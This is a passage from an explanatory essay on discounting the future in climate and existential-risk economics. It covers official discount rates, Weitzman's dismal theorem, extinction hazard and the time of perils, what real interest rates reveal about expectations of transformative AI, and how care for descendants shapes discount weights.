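A low discount rate also raises the value of growth. Under Stern's values, the economic gains from modest AI are worth a permanent 47% rise in consumption, compared with 7% under the economists' values. A planner with a low δ therefore has stronger reasons both to cut emissions and to invest in whatever makes later people richer. The damage estimates matter even more than the discount rate. When Ye and colleagues replaced DICE's damage function with two others from the literature, the carbon price for modest AI changed from $53 to $29 with one and to $599 with the other.

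### Official rates

In the United States, federal agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version uses 3% for costs and benefits that fall on consumption and 7% for those that displace private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, and still lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which brought back the 3% and 7% rates. The 2003 version also lets agencies add an analysis at a lower positive rate when a rule affects later generations.

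For $1 million of damage a century away, these changes moved the present value from $50,000 at 3% to $135,000 at 2% and back. At 7% it is about $900. Models that differ in other ways agree fairly well once they use the same rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) estimated $185 per tonne at a near-term rate of 2%, when the official American figure was $51. DICE-2023 gives $176 for 2020 at that rate. Since May 2025, however, the budget office has told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas damage unless the law requires it, so most climate rules no longer include a damage estimate to discount.

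The British Treasury's Green Book (2022 edition) derives its standard rate of 3.5% from the Ramsey rule. It sets δ at 0.5%, adds 1% for the risk of catastrophe and other unpredictable upheavals, and assumes an η of 1 and growth of 2%. The rate falls in steps after 30 years and reaches 1% after 300. The British rate starts higher than the American 3%, but because it falls, $1 million of damage 200 years away is worth $5,800 today on the British schedule and $2,500 at the American rate.

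### A richer future and a ruined one

In every example so far, future people have been richer, so η has only given the planner a reason to do less for them. If a catastrophe makes them poorer, g is negative and a higher η lowers the discount rate. When the planner doesn't know whether future people will be richer or poorer, both effects apply.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that people in a century will be four times as rich as today, and a 1% chance that they will have only a tenth of what people have now. The table gives the value of an extra unit of consumption in that century, relative to a unit today and before any pure time preference. (The probabilities are only illustrative.)

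| η | If people are richer | If they are ruined | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 100 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Raising η from 1 to 3 increases the value of the extra unit almost thirtyfold, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance of ruin. If there were no chance of ruin, the same change in η would cut the value to a sixteenth.

This applies to a unit that arrives in every future, but the benefit of cutting emissions may depend on which future occurs. DICE models damage as a share of output, so emission cuts save the most in rich futures, and this is why its discount rate includes an extra 2.5 percentage points. If cuts helped mostly in ruined futures, they would be insurance, and the adjustment should lower the rate instead. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that there is little evidence for the size of their adjustment.

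### The dismal theorem

In 2009 Weitzman took the argument about ruin to its limit. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to consumption today, so that y is zero if nothing changes and very negative in a ruined world. The value today of a certain extra unit in year t is

e^(−δt) × E[e^(−ηy)]

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. If y follows a normal distribution with known mean m and variance s², the average equals e^(−ηm + η²s²/2). This may be large, but it is finite.

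Weitzman then observed that nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, so they cannot rule out that the world is much more variable than it has looked. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into one with fat tails, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size, such as 1/|y|⁴.

The probability of extreme falls in consumption declines too slowly to offset the rise in marginal utility. With η = 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit a hundred times as valuable. Average marginal utility stays finite only if each such fall is more than a hundred times less likely than the last. With a tail of 1/|y|⁴, a fall to a millionth of today's consumption is about half as likely as a fall to a hundred-thousandth. The contributions to the average therefore keep growing as the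 outcomes get worse, and their sum is infinite. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything to carry one certain unit of consumption into the future. Raising δ does not help, because e^(−δt) times infinity is still infinite.

Weitzman thought climate change might fit the theorem. He read the published studies as giving about a 1% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C. In DICE, such warming would be bad but survivable. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the model's damage formula for 4 °C of warming, and extending it far beyond that, to 10 °C, gives a loss of about 35% of output. The carbon prices in the tables above therefore leave out the outcomes on which Weitzman's result depends.

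He suggested capping the loss rather than spending without limit, and basing the cap on the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from how much money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on the cap and on the shape of the tail, about which there is hardly any evidence. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in cost-benefit analyses of climate change.

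Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition conflicts with ordinary behaviour, because people accept small risks of death for modest gains. It would also require society to spend without limit on any remote danger that might ruin it, such as an asteroid. He added that a climate catastrophe in DICE requires several failures at once, including governments doing nothing for decades while the evidence accumulates.

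Robert Pindyck agreed in 2011 that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. With a bound, the expected value is finite however fat the tail. In the example above, capping the value of an extra unit at 100 times today's lowers the expected value at η = 3 from 10 to about 1. Pindyck also showed that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the bound, η and the damage. In his view, strong climate policy can be justified without fat tails.

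The replies refute the infinite result. If humanity dies out, it loses V, which is finite for any constant δ above zero as long as yearly welfare has a ceiling. Under Weitzman's utility function, however, a starving population is infinitely worse off than people today, so its starvation counts as worse than extinction for any finite V. The replies do not refute his more modest conclusion, because a finite bound can still be very high and nobody has observed where it lies.

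### Two catastrophes at once

The asteroid in Nordhaus's reply is one of several possible catastrophes besides climate change. If a small chance of disaster justifies a large sacrifice, society would have to make several such sacrifices at once, and it cannot make them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society also can't evaluate these sacrifices one at a time, even when every loss is finite.

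Suppose society would give up a share w of its consumption forever to avert a particular catastrophe and no other. Martin and Pindyck convert this share into a measure of benefit,

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

which has the useful property that the benefits of averting several independent catastrophes add up. Take η = 2 and two catastrophes, with w equal to 20% for each. Then B is 0.25 for each and 0.5 for both. Converting back, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert both, rather than 40%.

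Now let the cost of averting each one be 18% of consumption forever. Each project passes a separate cost-benefit test, because 18% is less than 20%. Averting one leaves society as well off as if its consumption had risen by 2.5% (0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025). Averting both leaves it only 0.9% better off (0.82 × 0.82 × 1.5 = 1.009). Society should therefore avert one and live with the other. Once one danger is gone, averting the second is worth only 16.7% of consumption. (These figures are an illustration rather than Martin and Pindyck's own.)

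If two government agencies each studied one of the dangers, each would recommend its own project, and together they would spend too much. A lower δ worsens this error because it raises B for every catastrophe and widens the gap between what society would pay for the projects separately and together.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

In the models above, the planner has a single set of preferences, although experts disagree about them and nobody can forecast growth or returns over a century. In 1998 Weitzman proposed averaging the weights that different rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. The results below assume that the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

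| Years from now | Average weight | Constant rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.187 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

The equivalent rate starts near the average of 3% and falls towards 1%, for the same reason that the most patient people come to dominate a population average. Brody and Hughston give the general result that, for any finite set of rates, the equivalent rate approaches the lowest of them in the long run. The argument requires the uncertainty to persist. If the rate were redrawn every year, high and low draws would cancel out and the equivalent rate would not fall.

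In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that a planner could just as well average what a dollar invested today will be worth in a century. The 5% case then dominates the average, and the equivalent rate over 100 years is 4.3% instead of 1.7%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved this conflict in 2010 by accounting for how rich people would be in each case. With that correction, both methods give a rate that falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

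Averaging also raises carbon prices. In DICE-2023, the average of the 2025 figures at discount rates of 1% and 5% is $304, three times the figure at 3%. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) applies the idea to individuals, calculating a separate social cost of carbon for each of 79,272 survey respondents from their time and risk preferences. But treating moral disagreement this way requires deciding how much each opinion should count.

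In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) prefers a method that avoids such weights. The planner assumes only that the right discount rate lies in an interval. For each policy and each rate in the interval, the planner calculates the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that rate. The planner then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

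For example, suppose a project costs C today and prevents $100 of damage in a century, and the right discount rate is somewhere between 1% and 5%. The benefit is worth $36.80 today at 1% and $0.70 at 5%. If the planner rejects the project and the right rate is 1%, the regret is $36.80 − C. If the planner accepts it and the right rate is 5%, the regret is C − $0.70. Accepting has the smaller maximum regret whenever C is below $18.70, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. Weitzman's average with equal odds gives the same limit, but here the planner has assigned no probabilities.

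In 2022, Manski, Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad applied the method to a model with uncertainty about both the climate and the discount rate. They used an interval that covered the discount rates in the literature, and their results pointed to a rate of about 2%. The model was simple, and Manski notes that it measured welfare by discounted world output, which ignores how income is distributed. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also compares policies by regret and finds a case for rapid emissions cuts at both of the discount rates it tests, though a high enough rate might weaken that case.

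With this method, people can still disagree about the ends of the interval, even if they no longer have to agree on a single rate. If the planner in the example includes Stern's δ of 0.1% as a possible discount rate, because growth might stop, the most the project can cost and still be worthwhile rises from $18.70 to about $46. Raising the upper end from 5% to 7% lowers that limit by only about 30 cents. The policy therefore depends largely on which low rates the planner considers credible enough to include.

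## The chance of extinction as a reason to discount

Whether a low discount rate is credible is partly an empirical question, because it depends on the extinction hazard M, the yearly chance that humanity ends. Even a planner whose δ is zero has a reason to discount for that chance.

### Survival odds as a discount rate

The economist Menahem Yaari worked out the logic in 1965 for a consumer who has no heirs to think of and does not know how long he will live. A constant yearly risk of death m acts on him like extra impatience, because he survives t years only with probability e^(−mt). The risk of extinction has the same effect on a planner who stands in for everybody:

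d(t) = e^(−δt) × e^(−Mt) = e^(−(δ + M)t)

The first factor is time preference, and the second is the probability that anyone will be alive. If δ is zero and M is 0.1% a year, a life in 2500 has a weight of about 62%. The planner would give that life full weight if they knew humanity would last that long.

Stern's 0.1% is an annual hazard in this sense, and it implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century and an expected future of 1,000 years. The Green Book's 1% allowance for catastrophe covers much besides extinction. If it covered only extinction, it would imply a 37% chance that humanity survives the century.

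Adding M to the running example changes V from 1/δ to 1/(δ + M), where δ is time preference alone, with no allowance for extinction. As before, 1% of a year's income, or 0.01 years of consumption, buys a reduction of one in 10,000 in the risk of extinction.

| Pure time preference δ | Extinction hazard M | Value of the future V | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 years | 0.05 years | Accept |
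| 0.1% | 1% | 91 years | 0.009 years | Decline |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 63 years | 0.006 years | Decline |
| 1.5% | 1% | 40 years | 0.004 years | Decline |

The patient planner accepts when the world is fairly safe and declines when it is dangerous. Raising M from 0.1% to 1% destroys more than four-fifths of V at the lower δ but only about a third at the higher one, because an impatient planner had already written off most of the years that extinction would take away. (If a year of life is worth four years' consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibration, the patient planner accepts in both cases.)

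### Deaths that births replace

In any year, a person is far more likely to die than humanity is to go extinct. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask when the two dangers affect patience in the same way. In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in a year that humanity survives, new people arrive at a birth rate b, and there is no other reason to discount. The discount factor is the weight on next year's welfare relative to this year's. The last two columns below show the corresponding yearly discount rates for a constant population, using illustrative values of 2% for m and ½ for α, which represents how much of a genome each birth passes on.

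| Whose welfare counts | Discount factor | Factor with constant population | Rate at M = 0.1% | Rate at M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| A dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M | 0.1% | 1.0% |

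A selfish individual is indifferent between dying alone and dying with everyone else. The head of a dynasty who cares equally about all its members can ignore m if births keep pace with deaths, because when one member dies before enjoying postponed consumption, another can enjoy it. Extinction also removes the heirs, so births cannot offset it. The genetic case falls between these two, because a death destroys a whole copy of a person's genome and a birth passes on only about half, so one birth per death does not make up the loss.

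Society's discount factor settles at 1 − M only after some time. In the early years the weights rise, because the model adds up the welfare of people born after the starting date, who are few at first. Expected welfare is finite only if the population's growth rate is below the hazard M. With growth of 1% a year and M at 0.1%, it is infinite unless people also discount for another reason.

Extinction is a reason to discount only because its date is uncertain. If everyone knew that humanity would end in exactly 300 years, the dynasty would give full weight to welfare in every year until then and none afterwards.

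Growiec and Prettner argue that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Acknowledging the danger could therefore make it worse. They suggest that this partly explains why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate disasters and accidents with AI.

The chance of extinction probably does not explain why people discount the future today. Growiec and Prettner themselves think that governments act as if M were close to zero, and a hazard that nobody takes into account cannot make anyone impatient. The effect on individuals would also be small. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey of experiments in which people discounted at an average of about 33% a year, and an extra percentage point would hardly change their choices.

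### When a greater danger is more worth averting

The conclusion is doubtful for planners as well. A higher M lowers the value of the future, but there is then also more danger for effort to remove. Which effect is larger depends on what the effort achieves. The table gives the benefit of five measures in years of consumption, with δ at 0.1%. (The calculations extend the running example and are not Growiec and Prettner's.)

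| Measure | Danger 0.01% | Danger 0.1% | Danger 1% | Danger 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this year's risk by 0.01 points, while M persists | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Cut M by 0.01 points for good | 91 | 26 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Cut M by a tenth for good | 8 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| Remove M for good | 91 | 500 | 909 | 990 |
| Cut a one-time danger p by a tenth, with safety afterwards | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

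Growiec and Prettner's argument implies that a cut of fixed size in extinction risk is worth less in a more dangerous world. If the cut lasts one year, its value is its size divided by δ + M. If it lasts forever, the divisor is (δ + M)², because the remaining danger also reduces the value of the cut in every later year.

A small proportional cut behaves differently. Removing a fraction f of M for good is worth approximately

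f × M / (δ + M)²

which rises with M until M equals δ and falls after that. At δ = 0.1% the peak comes at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and at δ = 1.5% it comes at 1.5%. So the paradox has the most scope for patient planners, who have the most to lose from extinction.

The paradox does not arise for a one-time danger followed by safety. Cutting the risk p by a fraction f is worth f × p × V, where V is the value of the future that survivors enjoy. Since V does not depend on p, the same fractional cut is worth more when p is higher. Jones likewise finds that optimal spending on AI risk rises with the risk.

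These figures treat the cost as a single payment. Laboratories need inspectors every year, however, and a hazard that discounts later benefits also discounts later costs. If welfare is proportional to consumption, the largest share of consumption worth giving up every year for a lasting proportional cut is

f × M / (δ + M)

The higher the hazard M, the larger the share of consumption a planner should be willing to give up to cut it by a tenth. This holds at every level of M. With δ at 0.1%, the share is 5% when M is 0.1% and 9% when M is 1%.

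Growiec and Prettner concede one exception to their argument. If people believed that a particular measure would lower the risk, they could approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. This exception is very wide, since nobody proposes to pay for a safety measure they expect to fail. Yet believing in a measure does not always remove the paradox. The planner in the table believes in all five measures and still gains less from the fixed cuts as the danger grows. A lower estimate of M restores the value of the future only if the measure removes a good part of the danger.

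The paradox applies fully to investments that pay off only if humanity survives but do nothing to help it survive, such as a sea wall built for the 23rd century. It also applies to distant dangers. If M is 1%, humanity has less than a 2% chance of lasting the 400 years until Summers and Zeckhauser's comet B arrives, so the missile is probably better used on comet A.

In 2009 Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a hazard that depends on policy. In their climate model, the stock of greenhouse gases determines the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so M enters the discount rate and each tonne emitted raises that rate. A single firm cannot noticeably change M, so it sees only a higher discount rate, which is a reason to care less about the future. A planner also sees that lower emissions raise the chance of reaching each later year without a catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel conclude that the planner should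 gradually bring emissions to a halt, while an unregulated economy emits too much. The firms behave much as *The Paradox of Doom* predicts, but a carbon tax would correct this without making anyone more patient.

### A time of perils

Using a constant M means assuming that it stays the same for thousands of years. Many people who worry about extinction instead expect what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a fairly short period in which humanity can already destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself.

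Ord defends discounting for extinction in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, but he argues that today's extinction risk is the wrong rate for the distant future. The risk may fall if humanity survives the next few centuries. Since nobody knows how far it would fall, a planner should average over the possible levels of risk. The lowest levels then largely determine the long-run discount rate, as the lowest rates do in Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates.

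The book puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, M would be about 0.18% a year. With δ at zero and M constant, V is about 550 years. If M instead drops to one in a million a year after a century, humanity can expect to last another million years if it survives that long. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 5.5 years in the first case and 10,000 years in the second.

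The philosopher David Thorstad used the first case to challenge the idea that a high risk of extinction makes mitigation enormously valuable. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same risk R. Surviving the present century is then worth v/R, counting that century and everything after it. A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fR, so its value is

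fR × v/R = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so even a measure that eliminated all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. Lasting measures are worth more, but their value falls as the risk rises. Halving the risk in every century is worth 50 centuries if R is 2%, but only five if R is 20%. Thorstad argued that to reach astronomical values, one has to assume that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He examined several reasons for expecting this, including space settlement and growing human wisdom, and found none convincing.

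The researcher Carl Shulman expects the extinction hazard to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He thinks that wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, that cheap detection and sterilisation will contain engineered diseases, and that well-behaved AI systems will vastly outnumber any rogue ones. States could also use jointly built and inspected AI systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for as long as they liked. He adds that his argument doesn't require certainty, because if the chance of reaching a near-zero hazard is above one half, the expected future is nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if it were certain.

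In the example above, even a 1% chance that M falls to one in a million raises the expected length of the future from about 550 years to almost 9,000. To dismiss the time of perils on these grounds, one would need to be almost certain that lasting safety cannot be achieved.

The doubts about safety still have some weight. Technology has so far kept producing new dangers, and a larger world may have more laboratories and more nuclear rivals. The fall in risk must also be extreme. A hazard of one in 10,000 a year gives an expected future of only 10,000 years, a hundredth of what one in a million gives. And a measure taken today is worth the full V only if it prevents extinction; if it merely delays the same disaster by a decade, it is worth only the value of that extra decade.

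The importance of this dispute depends on δ. At δ = 0.1%, the future after this century is worth 1,000 discounted years to the survivors if they are completely safe, and about 355 if they face a permanent annual hazard of 0.18%. Even this slight preference for the present reduces the ratio between the two values from nearly 2,000 to less than 3.

### What interest rates reveal

People who lend money for 30 years have a stake in whether anyone will be there to spend it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using this to find out what investors expect of AI. With the hazard written separately, the real interest rate in the simplest model is

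r = δ + M + ηg

People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth may raise them and extinction would make shares worthless.

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. If δ is 1% and η is 1, growth of 1% gives an r of 2%, which is close to normal, and growth of 30% gives an r of 31%.

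Chow and colleagues test the link between growth and interest rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so the yield measures the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates over 10 to 20 years went together with higher growth over the same period. Many of those periods overlap, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Chow and colleagues also use long-term forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries, and again find that real rates rise with expected growth.

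In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but far below what 30% growth would produce. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to market data in *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de.

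Low interest rates are evidence that investors do not confidently expect extinction or explosive growth, but they are compatible with a danger of extinction large enough to dominate a planner's calculation. If investors see a probability q that humanity will end before a 30-year bond matures, the bond loses a fraction q of its value and its yield rises by −ln(1 − q)/30. A 50% chance of extinction would raise the yield by 2.3 percentage points, which would be conspicuous, but a 10% chance would raise it by 0.35 points, which ordinary market movements could easily hide. Expecting explosive growth has a similar effect, since people who are twenty times as rich would get little from the bond's payment.

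Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the mechanism, objecting that economic growth takes different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that rapid growth need not raise interest rates if it brings new goods that keep extra spending worthwhile, or if people care only about their consumption relative to others'. Expected extinction would still raise rates in these cases. Uncertainty about growth can also lower rates.

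Nobody can collect on a correct prediction of extinction. An investor who is sure it is coming can gain only by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens. If she is wrong, she still has to repay the loan, so a cautious investor may prefer to plan for survival. Markets may so be slow to reflect a belief that extinction is near, even when some traders hold it.

The recent rise in real rates has many other possible causes. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in ten-year American yields between late February and September 2026 came from the real component, not expected inflation. That fits both faster expected growth and tighter monetary policy, and by November investors thought another rate increase by the Federal Reserve was almost certain. Halperin adds that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates whether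 or not the investment pays off.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used four daily estimates of the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. These estimates had risen by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021. If AI news had caused the rise, the estimates should have increased around the release of major AI models. They instead fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around those releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

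Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern over longer windows. They examined 30 release dates from four leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors apparently responded to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues' mechanism predicts.

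In a standard model, the average fall means that, per release, investors cut either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so rich that bonds no longer matter. Over 30 releases, the cuts to the estimated chance of an extreme outcome would total 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start in 2022 with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, or 58% over 30 years. That alone would have required a higher real rate than the 30-year bond then paid.

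Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss explanations that don't require a change in M. AI may shift income away from the people who buy safe bonds, who then expect to be poorer and save more. It may also enrich households that save most of what they gain. Or faster growth may make the US government a safer borrower, although the price of insurance against its default hardly changed around the time of the releases.

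## Care for successors and the discounting it implies

A discount rate can also come from how much people care about their successors. Mogensen, discussed earlier, asks whether special ties to descendants justify a positive δ. The models in this section set that moral question aside and calculate the discounting that a given amount of care implies. This discounting depends on what people care about as well as how much they care.

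### Three motives for a bequest

Suppose a mother has $630,000 to divide between her own consumption and a bequest to her son. He has the same motive for giving as she does, and will divide what he receives between himself and his daughter, neither of whom has any other money. Savings earn no interest, and η is 1. The mother could have any of three motives.

A mother with paternalistic altruism cares about what her son consumes, but not about his care for others. If her altruism is non-paternalistic, she cares about his whole wellbeing, which Millner (2016) defines to include his concern for his own descendants. A third motive is the pleasure of giving, which the economist James Andreoni called warm glow. It depends on the size of the gift, not on what the gift does for the son.

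In each case, let the mother give half as much weight to the object of her concern as to her own consumption. The table shows her bequest in three situations. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Motive | Bequest | If the son comes into $210,000 | If the son will have no child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-paternalistic | $270,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Paternalistic | $210,000 | $70,000 | $210,000 |
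| Warm glow | $210,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |

The non-paternalistic mother leaves the most because she also cares about her granddaughter, whose consumption gets a quarter (half of a half) of the weight of her own. The paternalistic mother leaves $210,000, of which her son spends $140,000 and passes on $70,000. From her point of view that $70,000 is wasted, and she would rather leave him an income for life that he could not pass on. The warm-glow mother leaves the same amount whatever happens to her family.

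The motives also differ when a danger would strike in the granddaughter's lifetime, after the son's death. Only the non-paternalistic mother would pay to prevent it for the granddaughter's sake. The warm-glow mother might pay too, but she would enjoy paying for a useless measure just as much.

### The dynasty

In 1974 Robert Barro used non-paternalistic altruism to show how people with short lives can behave like an infinitely lived planner. Let u₀ be the welfare that the present generation gets from its own consumption, and W₀ its whole wellbeing. It gives the next generation's whole wellbeing a weight of a, so

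W₀ = u₀ + aW₁

The next generation does the same, so W₁ = u₁ + aW₂. Substituting this into the first equation, and continuing for every later generation, gives

W₀ = u₀ + au₁ + a²u₂ + a³u₃ + …

The weights 1, a, a² and so on are exponential, like those of a single planner choosing for the whole family with a constant δ. They arise even if nobody in the dynasty cares directly about anyone beyond their own children.

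Barro was writing about government debt. If a government cuts taxes now and leaves the debt to the next generation, parents in such a dynasty save the tax cut and bequeath it. They also offset transfers from parent to child. If the government takes $210,000 from the mother in the example and gives it to her son, a non-paternalistic mother cuts her bequest from $270,000 to $60,000, and all three consume exactly what they did before. A warm-glow mother cuts hers by only $70,000, so the transfer makes her son richer.

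If generations are 30 years apart, the yearly rate that matches a is

δ = −ln(a) / 30

The table applies this to the running example of a one-in-10,000 cut in extinction risk.

| Weight a on the next generation | Yearly rate δ | Value of the future V | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 43 years | 0.004 years | 0.01 years | Decline |
| 0.9 | 0.35% | 285 years | 0.028 years | 0.01 years | Accept |

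The break-even weight is about 0.74. A smooth yearly rate slightly understates V, because the weight falls once per generation. If each generation counts for 30 years at its own weight, V is 30/(1 − a), which is 60 years when a = 0.5 and 300 years when a = 0.9, and the decisions are the same.

Whether parents value their children's consumption or their children's welfare can matter as much as how strongly they care. A paternalistic generation that gives its children's consumption a weight of 0.9 counts 30 years for itself, 27 for its children and nothing for later generations. Its V is therefore only 57 years, so it declines an offer that non-paternalistic parents accept when they give their children's welfare the same weight.

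### Caring directly about grandchildren

In Barro's dynasty, a grandmother cares about her granddaughter only because her son does, but many grandmothers would care even if their sons did not. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, derived how such direct care affects the discount weights. They wrote mainly about one person's care for their own later selves, but the same mathematics applies to generations.

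Let a₁ be the weight that a generation places directly on its children's whole wellbeing, a₂ the weight on its grandchildren's, and so on. The weight on the consumption welfare of generation t is then

d(t) = a₁d(t − 1) + a₂d(t − 2) + … + aₜd(0), with d(0) = 1

Each term is a different route by which a gain to generation t reaches the present one. A gain to the grandchildren, for instance, pleases the grandparents directly and also pleases them by making their children happier. If a₁ is 0.4, a₂ is 0.2 and there is no direct care beyond that, the weights are:

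- children: 0.4
- grandchildren: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.36
- great-grandchildren: 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.224

The sequence 1, 0.4, 0.36, 0.224 is not exponential. The yearly discount rate is 3.1% over the first generation, 0.35% over the second and 1.6% over the third, and it eventually settles at about 1.2%. Direct care for grandchildren can make them count for more than children. If the direct weights are 0.6 for children and 0.36 for grandchildren, children count for 0.6 in total and grandchildren for 0.72.

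The pattern is smoother when direct care extends to every later generation and shrinks by the same factor each time. Direct weights of 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on give 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256. There is one large drop between the present generation and its children, and after that the weight falls by a fifth per generation. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced weights of this kind in 1968 in a study of national saving, and economists now call them quasi-hyperbolic:

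d(t) = βφᵗ for every later generation

Here φ is the factor by which the weight falls from one later generation to the next, and β is an extra reduction that applies equally to every generation after the present one. In the example, φ is 0.8 and β is ½. Sáez-Martí and Weibull prove that direct care that shrinks geometrically always gives a β of ½. For other values of β, the direct weight on generation t is β(1 − β)ᵗ⁻¹φᵗ. When β is 1, this weight is zero for everyone beyond the children, as in Barro's dynasty.

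They also note the case in which direct care halves with every generation, as genetic kinship does. The discount weights are then 1, ½, ½, ½ and never fall further, so V is infinite unless something else limits the sum. With an extinction hazard M of 0.1% a year, V is about 515 years.

The same equation can be solved for the care that a set of discount weights implies, and the result is sometimes odd. The paternalistic mother gives her son's consumption a weight of ½ and her granddaughter's none. But her son's wellbeing includes his daughter's, so valuing his at ½ also gives some value to hers. To cancel that out, the mother's direct weight on her granddaughter's wellbeing must be −¼. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call such negative weights spite. They show that none arise if the discount rate never increases with distance into the future, so exponential and quasi-hyperbolic weights are both consistent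 with goodwill towards successors.

For an extinction that might happen now, only the total amount of direct care matters, because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − A), where A is the sum of the direct weights. Direct weights of 0.4 and 0.2 therefore give a V of 75 years, and so does a single weight of 0.6 on the children. (This application to extinction is an illustration, not part of their paper.) How the care is spread across generations matters for more distant dangers and for any plan that later people have to carry out.

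In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) start from conditions on how a generation ranks streams of consumption and derive the forms its altruism can take. One result is that anyone who cares directly about the wellbeing of all later generations must favour the present one in the way that quasi-hyperbolic weights do. Suppose each generation puts a direct weight of 0.4 on its children's wellbeing and 0.2 on its grandchildren's. A grandmother then values a unit for her granddaughter at 0.9 of a unit for her son (0.36/0.4), while the son values it at only 0.4 of a unit for himself. She therefore thinks he should pass on more than he wants to. In his position she would agree with him, so her plan for the family is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best today but later generations will not follow it.

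In Galperti and Strulovici's general model, the weight on one generation's consumption also depends on what the others consume. If extra wellbeing for successors matters less and less to the present generation, making the children richer lowers the weight on the grandchildren's consumption. This dependence disappears only when concern is proportional to successors' wellbeing, in which case the weights are exactly quasi-hyperbolic. Phelps and Pollak treated β = 1 as perfect altruism and anything lower as imperfect. Galperti and Strulovici suggest almost the reverse, because with β = 1 nobody cares directly about anyone after their own children.

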